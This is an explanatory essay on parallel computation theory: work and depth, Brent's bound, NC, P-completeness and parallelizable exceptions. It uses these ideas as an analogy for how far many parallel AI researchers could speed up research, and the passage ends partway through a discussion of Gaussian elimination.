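# Inherently sequential computation as an analogy for research by many parallel AI researchers

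## The question, and how parallel work is measured

Parallel computing uses many processors on one task at the same time. Some tasks divide among processors almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and hardware a problem needs, has exact terms for this difference. Some writers on AI progress apply the same idea to research. In their view, research, or its hardest part, is a chain of findings in which each depends on the one before, so a developer with a million AI researchers would finish little sooner than one with a thousand.

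Developers expect numbers of that order. Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the hardware behind a powerful AI model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If a developer ran a million such researchers, would research go a million times faster? If not, could we know that in advance from a theorem?

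Amodei's description contains two quantities that are easy to run together: the number of copies, and the serial speed of each one, meaning how fast it takes one step after another. They are not interchangeable. A researcher who works ten times as fast can get through whatever ten ordinary researchers do in a day, by taking their jobs in turn. Ten ordinary researchers can't always match the fast one, because if the second step needs the result of the first, nine of them have nothing to do. Serial speed shortens every chain of thought, whereas copies help only where there are things to do side by side. (Amodei adds that the physical world, or other software, may respond too slowly for the fast researcher to keep its full advantage.)

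Reports of large teams of agents often mix the two. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes thousands of agents working in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, each agent took one genetic change, and the run lasted 32 minutes, compared with an estimated months to a year for the same work by hand. The task divides about as easily as any in science, because no agent needs another's answer before it can start. Since the comparison is with human analysts, part of the gain also comes from the agents' serial speed, and the figures don't show how much.

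A single hard problem is a better test of what many copies can do. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days, and says that splitting a task achieves more in a given time "at least up to a point". In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam thinks that point comes early for hard problems, because more agents get through many problems faster but their gains on harder ones diminish very quickly. Finding that point for a given task requires a way to measure how far the task can be divided.

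### Work, depth and speedup

The standard way is to draw the task as a graph, as Zadeh and Santucci (2017), in *Distributed Algorithms and Optimization*, do. Each node is one step, which takes one unit of time. An arrow runs from one step to another whenever the second needs the first one's result. The *work* is the total number of steps, summed over everyone who does a part of the task. The *depth* is the number of steps on the longest path through the graph, that is, the longest chain in which each step must wait for the one before. Depth is also the time that remains when workers are unlimited, because then every step can start as soon as its inputs exist. (Textbooks also call it the span, or the critical path length.)

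Summing 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, no matter who performs them, because each addition turns two numbers into one. This total is the work. The obvious method keeps a running total, adding the second number to the first, the third to the result, and so on. Each addition after the first has to wait for the previous one, so the graph is a single chain and the depth is also 1,023. Adding workers does not make this method faster.

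But one can also add the numbers in pairs. The first level has 512 additions, none of which depends on the result of another. The second level adds the 512 partial sums in pairs, which takes 256 additions, and the number of additions keeps halving until the last level has only one. The work is still 1,023 additions, but the depth has dropped to 10.

Depth is therefore primarily a property of a method. Someone who knew only the running total might conclude that addition has to be done serially. The depth of a *task* is the depth of its shallowest method, and showing that no shallower method exists takes a separate argument. For the sum, that argument is short. After one level of additions, a result can depend on at most 2 of the original numbers, after two levels on at most 4, and after *k* levels on at most 2^*k*. The sum depends on all 1,024 numbers, and 1,024 is 2^10, so any method that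 adds two numbers at a time needs at least 10 levels. For most tasks, the argument is harder. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) write in *Limits to Parallel Computation* that nontrivial lower bounds on parallel time are notoriously difficult to establish.

*Speedup* is the time a task takes with the starting number of workers, divided by the time it takes with more. The sum in pairs takes 1,023 units of time with one worker and 10 with 512, a speedup of about 102. More than 512 workers cannot improve on that, because even the widest level has only 512 additions. For the same reason, the University of Washington's *Data Abstractions* (2012) points out that once there are half as many processors as numbers, adding more does not help. In general, the largest possible speedup over one worker is work divided by depth, a ratio that Kuhn (2019), in *Algorithm Theory*, calls the parallelism of the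 computation.

### How long a given number of workers takes

Real developers have more than one worker and fewer than infinitely many. Write *W* for the work, *D* for the depth and *T*(*p*) for the time that *p* workers need if they share out the steps sensibly. Then

max(*W*/*p*, *D*) ≤ *T*(*p*) ≤ *W*/*p* + *D*.

The left side holds for two reasons. First, *p* workers finish at most *p* steps in one unit of time, so *W* steps take them at least *W*/*p* units. Second, the steps on the longest chain happen one at a time, however many workers there are, so the computation takes at least *D* units. With 16 workers on the sum, *W*/*p* is 1,023/16, or just under 64, and *D* is 10, so the sum takes at least 64 units.

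The right side is Brent's bound, which Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved as a lemma on the way to a larger result. It is less obvious, because workers sometimes stand idle and one might fear that the idle time mounts up. To see that it can't mount up very far, go through the graph level by level. Suppose level *i* holds *m* steps. None of them needs another, so *p* workers clear the level in *m*/*p* units, rounded up, which is less than *m*/*p* + 1. Now add over all the levels. The *m*/*p* terms come to *W*/*p*, and the 1s come to *D*. For 16 workers the bound is 63.9 + 10 = 73.9, so the sum takes at most 73 whole units. (Brent's own version is a shade tighter, *D* + (*W* − *D*)/*p*, which gives 73.3.)

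The true figure is 67 units, which lies between the two. Sixteen workers need 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 units for the first five levels and one unit for each of the remaining five.

| Workers | Lower bound | Time, adding in pairs | Brent's bound | Speedup over one worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,033 | 1 |
| 16 | 63.9 | 67 | 73.9 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 16.0 | 21 | 26.0 | 48.7 |
| 512 | 10 | 10 | 12.0 | 102.3 |
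| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 102.3 |

The speedup depends heavily on the starting number of workers. Going to a million workers gives a speedup of 102 from one worker, but 6.7 from 16 and only 2.1 from 64. An AI developer that already runs thousands of agents is like the later rows, and has already made the easiest gains.

The word "sensibly" matters in the definition of *T*(*p*) because the time depends on how the work is scheduled. Virginia Tech's *Theory of Algorithms* (2014) treats the same case, 1,024 numbers and 16 processors, with a cruder schedule. It starts from a method for 1,024 processors and has each real processor imitate 64 of them at every one of the ten levels, whether or not those 64 have anything to do. That takes 640 units, a speedup of less than 2. Brent's schedule is faster because it spends no time imitating idle processors.

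A more serious problem is that working level by level requires a map of the whole graph, which nobody has at the start of a research project. The same bound holds without a map, provided that no worker stands idle while a step is ready to start. In each unit of time, either all *p* workers are busy or at least one is idle. All *p* can be busy for at most *W*/*p* units before the work runs out. If a worker is idle, the others must be carrying out every ready step, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one step, so this can happen at most *D* times. The total time is therefore still at most *W*/*p* + *D*. The rule assumes that workers can recognise a ready step, which is much easier in arithmetic than in research.

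The right side of the inequality is never more than double the left (lecture slides, Utrecht University). Work and depth therefore determine the time to within a factor of two for a given number of workers, and the value of extra copies depends almost entirely on the ratio *W*/*D*. Once the number of workers reaches that ratio, the time is at most 2*D*, and adding more workers can at most halve it.

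This makes the claim about a thousand and a million researchers precise. If a project's work is at most a thousand times its depth, going from a thousand copies to a million saves at most half the time. If the work is a million times the depth, the same increase makes the project at least 500 times faster. Making each worker ten times as fast instead divides both *W*/*p* and *D* by ten, so the project takes a tenth of the time whatever the shape of its graph.

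### Two model machines, and what they omit

To prove theorems about parallel time, one has to say what counts as a step. Theorists mostly use two models for this.

The first is the parallel random access machine, introduced independently by Fortune and Wyllie and by Goldschlager. As Greenlaw and colleagues describe it, the machine has an unlimited supply of numbered processors, each with a private memory, and one large shared memory. The processors run in lockstep. In each unit of time, a processor can read a cell of the shared memory, do a simple operation and write a cell. To add numbers in pairs, one processor reads the first two numbers and writes their total, and at the next level another processor reads that total.

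The versions of the machine differ in what happens when two processors try to access the same cell at once, and this can change the depth of a task. Finding the largest of *n* numbers by comparing pairs takes log *n* levels. Zadeh and Santucci remark that the depth falls to the order of log log *n* if several processors may write to one cell and the machine keeps an arbitrary one of the values.

The second model, the Boolean circuit, is closer to hardware. It consists of gates that each compute a simple logical function of at most two bits, such as "and", "or" or "not", and wires that carry the results onward and never loop back. It has no memory. A circuit is thus a graph of steps. Its size, the number of nodes, measures work, and its depth, the number of levels between input and output, measures parallel time. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a general method needs a family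 of circuits, one for each length. Theorists usually also require that a simple program can generate the whole family. Without that condition, one could build answers into the circuits, even answers to questions that no algorithm can settle.

The two models agree well enough for the purposes of the theory. A parallel machine can run a circuit by giving each gate its own processor and running one short loop once for each level of the circuit. A circuit can simulate the machine with one block of gates per unit of time, where each block adds a number of levels proportional to the logarithm of the input size. Because these translations add so little time or depth, a task that is "inherently sequential" in one model is so in the other. The term describes problems that seem to resist large speedups, usually because of an unavoidable data dependency, according to University of Wisconsin's *Parallel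 complexity theory* (1999).

The main thing both models leave out is communication. Brent explicitly ignores the time needed to fetch data, store results and pass them between processors. Critics have long objected that no real machine gives every processor access to a huge shared memory in one unit of time. Circuits are a little more realistic, because combining bits from *p* sources takes at least log₂ *p* levels of two-input gates, but they still omit the time a signal takes to travel along a wire. Neither model includes anything like a researcher reading a colleague's results.

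The time workers spend communicating can matter a great deal. Suppose that 1,024 numbers are split equally among the workers, and that passing a partial sum from one worker to another takes as long as 100 additions. With 512 workers, the sum takes ten levels of addition and nine rounds of passing, or the time of 910 additions, which is little better than the 1,023 that a single worker needs. Sixteen workers, who each add 64 numbers before passing on a sum, need 467. Eight workers need 430, less than either larger group.

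Delays like these can only add time, so the lower bound, max(*W*/*p*, *D*), still holds when workers have to talk to each other. Brent's bound, however, depends on messages taking little time. Someone who argues that extra copies will *not* help can therefore use the lower bound unchanged, provided that the depth really is large. To argue that extra copies will help, they would also have to account for communication.

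The proviso is the hard part. It leaves open which tasks have great depth no matter what method one uses, and whether research is one of them.

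## What it means for a problem to be P-complete

Proving that a task has no shallow method is very hard, so theorists mostly compare tasks instead. They show that a fast parallel method for one task would yield fast parallel methods for a huge number of others, including many tasks for which people have searched for years without success. A task in P with this property is *P-complete*. The exact definition depends on what counts as a fast parallel method and a fair comparison.

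### P, NC and the levels of NC

Let *n* be the size of the input in bits. *P* is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*^2 or *n*^3. *NC* (short for "Nick's Class", after Nick Pippenger) is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of log *n*. Formally, both classes contain only yes/no questions. This is a minor restriction, because you can split a problem with a numerical answer into one yes/no question per binary digit and answer them all in parallel.

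Circuit depth divides NC into levels. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with a depth of at most a constant times log *n*. For NC2 the depth may grow like (log *n*)^2, for NC3 like (log *n*)^3, and so on, and NC is all these levels together. As before, a simple program must be able to generate the family of circuits, a condition known as uniformity. Multiplying two *n*-bit numbers is in NC1, while finding the rank of a matrix (how many of its rows are independent) is in NC2.

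Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor can do the work of polynomially many processors in turn and still finish in polynomial time. The theory's central open question is whether every problem in P is also in NC.

Greenlaw and colleagues justify combining polylogarithmic time with polynomially many processors by using the lower bound *W*/*p*, where *W* is the number of steps the best method takes on one processor and *p* is the number of processors. If *W* is *n*^3, then *p* processors need at least *n*^3/*p* units of time, and reducing this to a power of log *n* takes almost *n*^3 processors. Anyone who wants polylogarithmic time must therefore allow a polynomial number of processors. An exponential number would be impractical for all but the smallest inputs. The time saved is very large, since for an input of a million bits, log *n* is about 20 and (log *n*)^2 is about 400.

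Sorting shows how using more processors can save time. To sort *n* items, a parallel algorithm can assign a processor to each pair of items and make all the comparisons at once. An item's place in the sorted list depends only on how many items are smaller than it. That count is a sum of zeros and ones, which the processors can add in pairs in log *n* rounds. About *n*^2 processors can therefore sort the list in time proportional to log *n*.

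Allowing any power of log *n* is also practical, because it absorbs the small factors that come from translating between parallel machines and circuits, so it doesn't matter which model one starts from.

Membership in NC describes only how running time grows with input size, though, and it can be a poor guide to which method is faster at the sizes people actually have. For example, a running time of (log *n*)^4 qualifies and √*n* does not, even though √*n* is smaller until *n* reaches about 10^13.

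### Fast parallel reductions

A reduction from problem B to problem A is a procedure that turns every input of B into an input of A with the same answer. Anyone who can solve A can solve B by translating first. For P-completeness, the translation must be in NC. If it could take polynomial time on one processor, it could solve B and output an input of A already known to have the same answer, and we would learn nothing about A from the reduction.

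Some natural ways of using one problem to solve another fail this test. An example is maximum flow, the problem of finding how much can pass from a source to a destination through a network of pipes with limited capacities. Suppose we have a box that computes whether the maximum is below any number *k* we choose. We can then find the maximum by repeatedly halving the range, which takes *m* queries if the maximum has *m* binary digits. Each query depends on the result of the previous one, so the queries have to run one after another, however many processors we have, according to notes from the University of Wisconsin. If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, this is not a fast parallel procedure, even if the box returns each result instantly.

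A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every problem in P has a fast parallel reduction to it. If even one P-complete problem A is in NC, then all of P is, because any problem B in P can be solved by translating its input into an input of A and running the fast parallel algorithm for A. The translation uses polynomially many processors for a short time, so it turns an input of size *n* into one of size at most *n*^*c*, for some fixed *c*. The algorithm for A then takes time bounded by a power of log(*n*^*c*), which equals *c* times log *n*, so the whole procedure still takes polylogarithmic time. The number of processors also stays polynomial, since a power of a power of *n* is again a power of *n*.

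Read in the other direction, the result says that if any problem in P lies outside NC, then every P-complete problem does.

### The circuit value problem

A problem in P is P-complete if every problem in P, including those nobody has thought of yet, can be reduced to it efficiently in parallel. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute a Boolean circuit's output from its inputs.

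Here is a small case, with inputs *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1.

| Gate | What it computes | Level | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* and *b* | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | *b* or *c* | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | not gate 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | gate 2 and gate 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | gate 4 and *c* | 4 | 1 |

The output, gate 5, is 1. The work is 5 and the depth is 4, so one worker takes five units of time and any larger team takes four. If we change *b* to 1, the change travels down the whole chain, so gate 1 becomes 1 and gates 3, 4 and 5 become 0.

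If we set *c* to 0 instead, gate 5 is 0 whatever gate 4 outputs, so we can give the answer without looking at the rest of the circuit. A deep circuit can therefore sometimes be solved in fewer steps than it has levels. Working through the circuit level by level, the method given in *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, is barely faster than using a single worker when a circuit with *n* gates is almost *n* levels deep. To put the problem in NC, someone would have to find shortcuts that work for every deep circuit, including those that look nothing like the case where *c* is 0.

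### Ladner's proof

In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that the circuit value problem is P-complete. It is in P because one worker can evaluate the gates in order. The harder part is turning an arbitrary problem in P into a question about a circuit. Ladner did this by converting a machine's computation into a circuit with one layer for each time step.

The machine is a Turing machine, the standard minimal model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned over one cell. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head and its own internal state, which is one of finitely many. A fixed table then determines the symbol it writes, its next state and whether the head moves one cell left or right. For any problem in P there is such a machine that gives the answer within *t* steps, where *t* is a polynomial in *n*. In that time the head can reach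 at most *t* + 1 cells.

We can lay out the machine's run as a grid with one row for each moment and one column for each cell. Each square contains the symbol in that cell at that moment, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's state. The head moves at most one cell per step, so each square depends on only three squares in the row before, the one directly above and its two neighbours. A small block of gates can compute the new record from the three old ones, and because the machine's table never changes, the same block works for every square. The circuit's input is the machine's starting tape. Its output comes from the cell in the last row where the machine leaves its answer, and is 1 exactly when that answer is yes.

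This circuit is easy to write down in parallel. All the blocks are alike, and a block's position determines which three blocks feed it, so each processor can write out its own block without waiting for the others or simulating the machine. Any work that has to happen in sequence is left to the evaluation of the circuit, which has one layer of blocks for each step of the machine.

The grid also shows that dividing a graph's work by its depth can overstate how much useful work there is to do in parallel. A machine that runs for 1,000 steps gives about a million blocks in 1,000 layers, or about 1,000 blocks per layer, which is enough to occupy a thousand workers. But nearly all the blocks in each layer only copy a symbol that hasn't changed, and the machine itself did the job in 1,000 steps.

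Ladner's work grew out of Stephen Cook's question of whether every problem in P could be solved with very little memory. Cook had found the first P-complete problem two years earlier while studying that question. According to Greenlaw and colleagues, Leslie Goldschlager seems to have been the first to connect such problems with the limits of parallel machines, in his dissertation.

### Other P-complete problems

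Once one problem is known to be P-complete, proving that others are is much easier. Reductions can be chained, so translating circuits into a new problem in P is enough to show that it is P-complete. In practice, this means building gates and wires from the elements of the new problem.

With linear inequalities the construction takes a few lines. Each wire is represented by a number between 0 and 1. A gate *w* = *u* and *v* becomes the inequalities *w* ≤ *u*, *w* ≤ *v* and *w* ≥ *u* + *v* − 1. If *u* and *v* are both 1, the last inequality means *w* must be 1, and if either is 0, one of the first two means *w* must be 0. A "not" gate is *w* = 1 − *u*, and "or" gates are no harder. With the added condition that the output equals 1, the whole system has a solution exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Linear programming, which means finding the best solution to a set of linear inequalities, is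 among the most widely used tools in planning and logistics. The construction shows that it is as hard to parallelise as anything in P.

Maximum flow is also P-complete, but the reduction uses networks that few people would meet in practice. It represents a 1 carried by a connection from gate number *i* as a flow of 2^*i* units, so the pipe capacities grow exponentially with the number of gates. When the capacities are small, a fast randomized parallel algorithm finds a maximum flow with high probability.

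Another example, from logic, is Horn-clause inference, the problem of deciding whether a given conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. Each rule is a Horn clause, which has at most one conclusion, such as "if A and B, then C". An "and" gate becomes the rule "if *u* and *v*, then *w*", an "or" gate becomes the two rules "if *u*, then *w*" and "if *v*, then *w*", and the inputs that are 1 become the facts. (These rules cover only circuits without "not" gates, but such circuits are enough, for a reason given below.) A conclusion can be drawn only once all the premises of some rule for it are established. Of the problems mentioned here, this one looks most like a chain of research findings.

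Ladner's grid, in which each square depends on its neighbours a moment earlier, is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all update at once by a local rule. So for at least some rules, predicting a cell's state many steps ahead is P-complete. This is true even for some much simpler rules than Ladner's. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* builds "and" gates, "or" gates and bends in wires using a rule in which each cell adopts the state that most of its neighbourhood has. The construction needs three dimensions so that wires can pass over one another.

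The 1995 catalogue by Greenlaw and colleagues has about 140 entries, or closer to 500 with variants, covering graph theory, scheduling, geometry, games and formal languages. Researchers are still adding to the list, for instance with *Local Homophily on Bicolored Graphs is P-complete* (2026). They usually keep P-completeness proofs short by starting from the most restricted kind of circuit they can. For example, *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines a kind of circuit without "not" gates in which every inner gate has exactly two wires in and two out.

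All these problems can encode arbitrary circuits. A single answer may depend on a long series of intermediate results, and whoever sets the problem can choose how those results depend on one another. The argument doesn't work for problems that lack this freedom.

### Monotone circuits, planar circuits and circuits that are both

A circuit is *monotone* if it has only "and" and "or" gates. Evaluating monotone circuits is still P-complete, because any circuit can be converted into a monotone one by carrying each value on two wires, one for the value and one for its opposite. Swapping the two wires negates the value. An "and" gate becomes two gates, one computing "*u* and *v*" for the first wire and the other computing "not *u* or not *v*" for the second, using the opposites already available. The new circuit is roughly twice as large and needs no "not" gates, as long as the inputs come with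 their opposites.

A circuit is *planar* if one can draw it on paper without any wires crossing. This restriction doesn't help either. If wires carrying *a* and *b* run side by side and the two values must swap sides, we can compute *a* xor *b* between them, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. Taking the xor of this value with *a* on the left gives *b*, and taking its xor with *b* on the right gives *a*, so the values swap without any wires crossing. For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the middle value is 1, the left side becomes 0 and the right side becomes 1. Planar circuits can therefore do whatever ordinary circuits do, and evaluating them is P-complete.

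Neither trick works when the circuit must be both planar and monotone. The crossing trick uses xor gates, which need "not" gates, and a monotone circuit has none. The trick for doing without "not" gates needs wires that cross, which a planar circuit can't have. The failure of these tricks doesn't prove that the problem is easy, but the planar monotone circuit value problem is in fact in NC. The first fast methods handled circuits whose inputs all lie on one face of the drawing, and later ones allowed inputs anywhere. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (2012) uses circuits with all inputs on one face to check quickly, in parallel, whether a recorded run of a system obeyed its specification.

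A planar monotone circuit can have a chain of thousands of gates, each of which needs the output of the one before, yet a parallel method can evaluate the circuit in polylogarithmic depth. As with the running total, the long chain comes from one way of doing the task, though here the faster method is much harder to find.

The University of Wisconsin notes contain other pairs of this sort. Given two formulas with variables, it is P-complete to decide whether one can make them identical by substituting terms for variables in both, but if substitutions are allowed in only one of them the problem is in NC. Or take a table that says how to combine any two elements of a set. Deciding whether some element can be produced from a few starting elements is P-complete in general. If the operation is associative, so that the grouping makes no difference, the problem is in NC. (Associativity is also what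 lets us add 1,024 numbers in pairs.)

Some problems have not been shown to be either P-complete or in NC. One is finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until a division leaves no remainder. For example, 1,071 divided by 462 leaves 147, 462 divided by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. Each division needs the remainder from the one before, and for *n*-bit numbers the number of divisions can be proportional to *n*, so the problem looks sequential. But nobody has found a way to build circuits out of common divisors, which a proof of P-completeness would require, or a method that would put the problem in NC. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo listed it as open in *A Compendium of Problems Complete for P* in 1991, and it is still the standard example of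 an unclassified problem.

Evaluating circuits of comparators is another example. A comparator takes two bits and puts the smaller on one wire and the larger on the other, and such circuits cannot copy a bit. *The Complexity of the Comparator Circuit Value Problem* (2012) recounts that researchers hoped to prove this problem P-complete, as many other variants of the circuit value problem had been, but didn't succeed. Ashok Subramanian had shown that for sets of gates that can copy a bit, the problem is always either in NC or P-complete.

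### Whether NC differs from P

Nobody has proved that NC differs from P. The theorems show that if any problem in P is outside NC, then every P-complete problem is. Calling P-complete problems "inherently sequential" therefore assumes that NC and P differ. Greenlaw and colleagues write that they know of no problem in P that is provably inherently sequential, and they point out that nobody has ruled out that NC equals even NP, a class that contains many famously intractable problems. Mathematicians can prove that NC is smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, but this doesn't show that NC is smaller than P. Most theorists nevertheless believe that it is.

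Part of the reason is that people have tried to show that the two classes are equal and failed. The known general methods for speeding up arbitrary sequential computations achieve very little. The best one that Greenlaw and colleagues report turns a circuit of *T* gates into one of depth about *T*/log *T*. For a million gates, this is a speedup of about 20, ignoring constant factors, and the number of gates needed would have roughly 15,000 digits.

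Much better speedups are possible for machines with very little memory. A machine with about log *n* bits of memory has only polynomially many possible configurations. Parallel processors can therefore run the second half of its computation from every possible midpoint while the first half is still running, then keep the run that started from the midpoint the first half reached. Splitting each half repeatedly in the same way reduces the time to a power of log *n*. With *n* bits of memory, there are 2^*n* possible midpoints, which is too many to run in parallel.

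If the circuit value problem were in NC, an algorithm could evaluate any circuit with very little memory. The obvious way to save memory is to store the values of some gates, discard others and recompute them when needed, but this provably cannot save enough. For certain circuits with *n* gates, every such schedule has to keep on the order of *n*/log *n* values at once. A successful method would have to do something other than store and recompute the values of single gates, and no known algorithm does so in any substantial way.

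The other part of the case is that P-complete problems reduce to one another. Linear programming, network flow and logical inference have attracted separate groups of researchers, many with strong practical reasons to want faster methods. A polylogarithmic parallel algorithm for any one of these problems would have yielded one for the others, so each group's failure to find one is evidence that none exists for any of them.

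It is less clear how strong this evidence is. If all P-complete problems are in a sense the same problem, then several hundred unsolved entries in a catalogue are not several hundred independent pieces of evidence. The label also discourages further attempts, since a programmer who learns that a problem is P-complete is likely to stop looking for a polylogarithmic method, which is one purpose of the theory. Greenlaw and colleagues call the evidence compelling but ultimately inconclusive, and that still seems right. It is good enough for a programmer deciding how to spend the next month, but it is weaker support for a claim that some task *cannot* be sped up.

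Even if NC were proved to differ from P, P-complete problems might still allow large parallel speedups, despite being called "inherently sequential". The proof would mean that no method with polynomially many processors solves every case of a P-complete problem in polylogarithmic time. It would not rule out a method that takes √*n* time where one processor takes *n*, a thousandfold speedup for an input of size one million.

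## Tasks that look sequential and still yield to parallelism

The method children learn for long addition is sequential. You can't finish a column until you know whether the column to its right produced a carry, which may depend on the column before that, and so on. Yet computers add long numbers in far fewer sequential steps than there are digits. Other tasks that look just as sequential also have parallel methods that need few sequential steps, and many P-complete problems allow very large speedups even without such a method.

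### Carries in addition

If the two digits in a column add up to 10 or more, the column makes a carry whatever happens to its right. If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on a carry if it receives one. If they add up to 8 or less, it never produces a carry. We can therefore label every column at the same time, before knowing any of the carries, as M for make, P for pass or S for stop.

Two neighbouring blocks together take the left block's label if it is M or S, and the right block's label if it is P. To add 52,714,638 and 31,285,364, each column combines its label with the one that is one place to its right at the first level, two places at the second, and four places at the third.

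| Column, counted from the right | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Second number | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Label | S | S | P | P | P | P | P | M |
| After level 1 | S | S | P | P | P | P | M | M |
| After level 2 | S | S | P | P | M | M | M | M |
| After level 3 | S | S | M | M | M | M | M | M |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

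After one level a label accounts for two columns, after two levels for four, and after three levels for eight. The last row of labels therefore shows which columns actually produce a carry, and all the columns can fill in their final digits at once. By hand, the carry from the rightmost column travels through five columns one at a time. The parallel method takes three levels, and would take 20 for a number with a million digits.

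This technique, called *parallel prefix*, computes all the running totals of a sequence in parallel, for any associative operation. The version in the table uses about *n* log *n* combinations for *n* digits, which is more work than the method taught at school. Richard Ladner and Michael Fischer found an arrangement that keeps the work proportional to *n* and the depth proportional to log *n*.

The trick is to work out what each column would do with either possible carry, instead of waiting for the actual carry. Greenlaw and colleagues point out that the same trick works for any machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each input symbol corresponds to a small table that gives the next state for every current state, and parallel prefix combines the tables. The trick works well only if little information passes from one step to the next, as with the fast simulation of machines with little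 memory.

### Settling for any valid answer

A graph can show which tasks can't run at the same time, with a vertex for each task and an edge between any two that conflict. A set of vertices is *independent* if no edge joins two of them, and *maximal* if adding any other vertex would break this rule. A simple greedy method finds such a set by going through the vertices in some fixed order and adding each one unless a neighbour is already in. The method is greedy because it never reconsiders a choice.

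Stephen Cook proved that determining whether a given vertex ends up in the greedy set is P-complete. Greenlaw and colleagues credit a short proof to Richard Anderson. A vertex enters the set exactly when none of its earlier neighbours has entered, just as a "nor" gate outputs 1 exactly when none of its inputs is 1. So one can turn any circuit of "nor" gates into a graph by replacing gates with vertices and wires with edges, and numbering each gate after its inputs. One extra vertex, first in the order and joined to every input that is 0, keeps those inputs out of the set. Any circuit can be built from "nor" gates, so the greedy pass can evaluate any circuit.

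The proof depends on choosing the order. If any maximal independent set will do, the problem is in NC. Richard Karp and Avi Wigderson gave a fast parallel method in 1985, and Michael Luby published a much simpler one soon after. Luby's method puts the vertices in random order, adds to the set every vertex that comes before all its neighbours, removes those vertices and their neighbours from the graph, and repeats with a new random order. On average each round removes at least a constant fraction of the remaining edges, so the number of rounds grows only as log *n*.

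Suppose eight vertices, A to H, form a row, each joined to the next. In alphabetical order the greedy pass chooses A, C, E and G. Even if each vertex enters once all its earlier neighbours have been excluded, this takes four rounds, because C must wait for B, which must wait for A. A row of a thousand vertices would take 500 rounds. The random order F, C, G, A, D, H, B, E takes only two. F, C and A each come before all their neighbours, so they enter together in the first round and exclude B, D, E and G, which leaves only H for the second. The resulting set differs from the alphabetical one but is also maximal.

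Luby's method draws a new random order for every round. *Greedy Sequential Maximal Independent Set and Matching are Parallel on Average* (Blelloch, Fineman and Shun, 2012) showed that a single random order drawn at the start is enough. On any graph with *n* vertices, the greedy pass then almost certainly takes at most a constant multiple of (log *n*)^2 rounds. *Tight Analysis of Parallel Randomized Greedy MIS* (Fischer and Noever, 2017) reduced the (log *n*)^2 to log *n*, which is the best possible in general. Because the order stays fixed, the parallel version returns the same set as the one-at-a-time version. So although computing the greedy set is P-complete when the order is part of the input, it has small depth for nearly all orders.

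Part of the explanation is that a long chain of possible dependencies doesn't always take many rounds to resolve. Blelloch and colleagues give the example of a graph in which every vertex is a neighbour of every other. The longest chain runs through all *n* vertices, but the first vertex enters the independent set and excludes all the rest, so the computation takes one round. The length of the longest chain therefore overestimates the depth by a factor of *n*.

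The result also holds on real hardware. With 32 processors, Blelloch and colleagues' programs ran 14 to 24 times as fast as with one. Their program for independent sets was always 4 to 8 times faster than their version of Luby's method, which needed many more processors to beat an ordinary sequential program. Their program did less work because it processed only the first part of the remaining order in parallel at any time, since a vertex far down the order will probably be excluded before its turn comes.

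Relaxing a problem does not always make it parallelizable. Greenlaw and colleagues prove that, unless NC equals P, no NC algorithm can give even a very rough estimate of the size of the greedy set, one that may be wrong by any fixed power. Dropping the requirement to match one particular procedure does help. This is also true of packing items into bins. A standard rule takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room, which gives a packing within 11/9 of the optimum. Finding the packing this rule produces is P-complete, but an NC algorithm finds another packing with the same guarantee.

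### A different method for the same answer

A system of linear equations usually has only one solution, so there is no easier answer to settle for. The freedom lies in how one gets there. Take

4*x* + *y* = 9 and 2*x* + 3*y* = 7.

Gaussian elimination subtracts half the first equation from the second, which leaves 2.5*y* = 2.5. So *y* is 1 and, from the first equation, *x* is 2. With *n* unknowns there are *n* stages, and each starts from the equations the previous one produced. To keep rounding errors small, programs use partial pivoting, which means that at each stage they eliminate with the equation whose coefficient for the current unknown, the pivot, is largest in absolute value. That choice depends on all the arithmetic so far.

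Stephen Vavasis proved that determining whether the pivot in a given column is positive is P-complete. His construction encodes a circuit of NAND gates in the coefficients. It needs only small numbers, such as −3.9, 4 and 1, so the hardness does not come from enormous numbers, whereas in the known proof for maximum flow it does.

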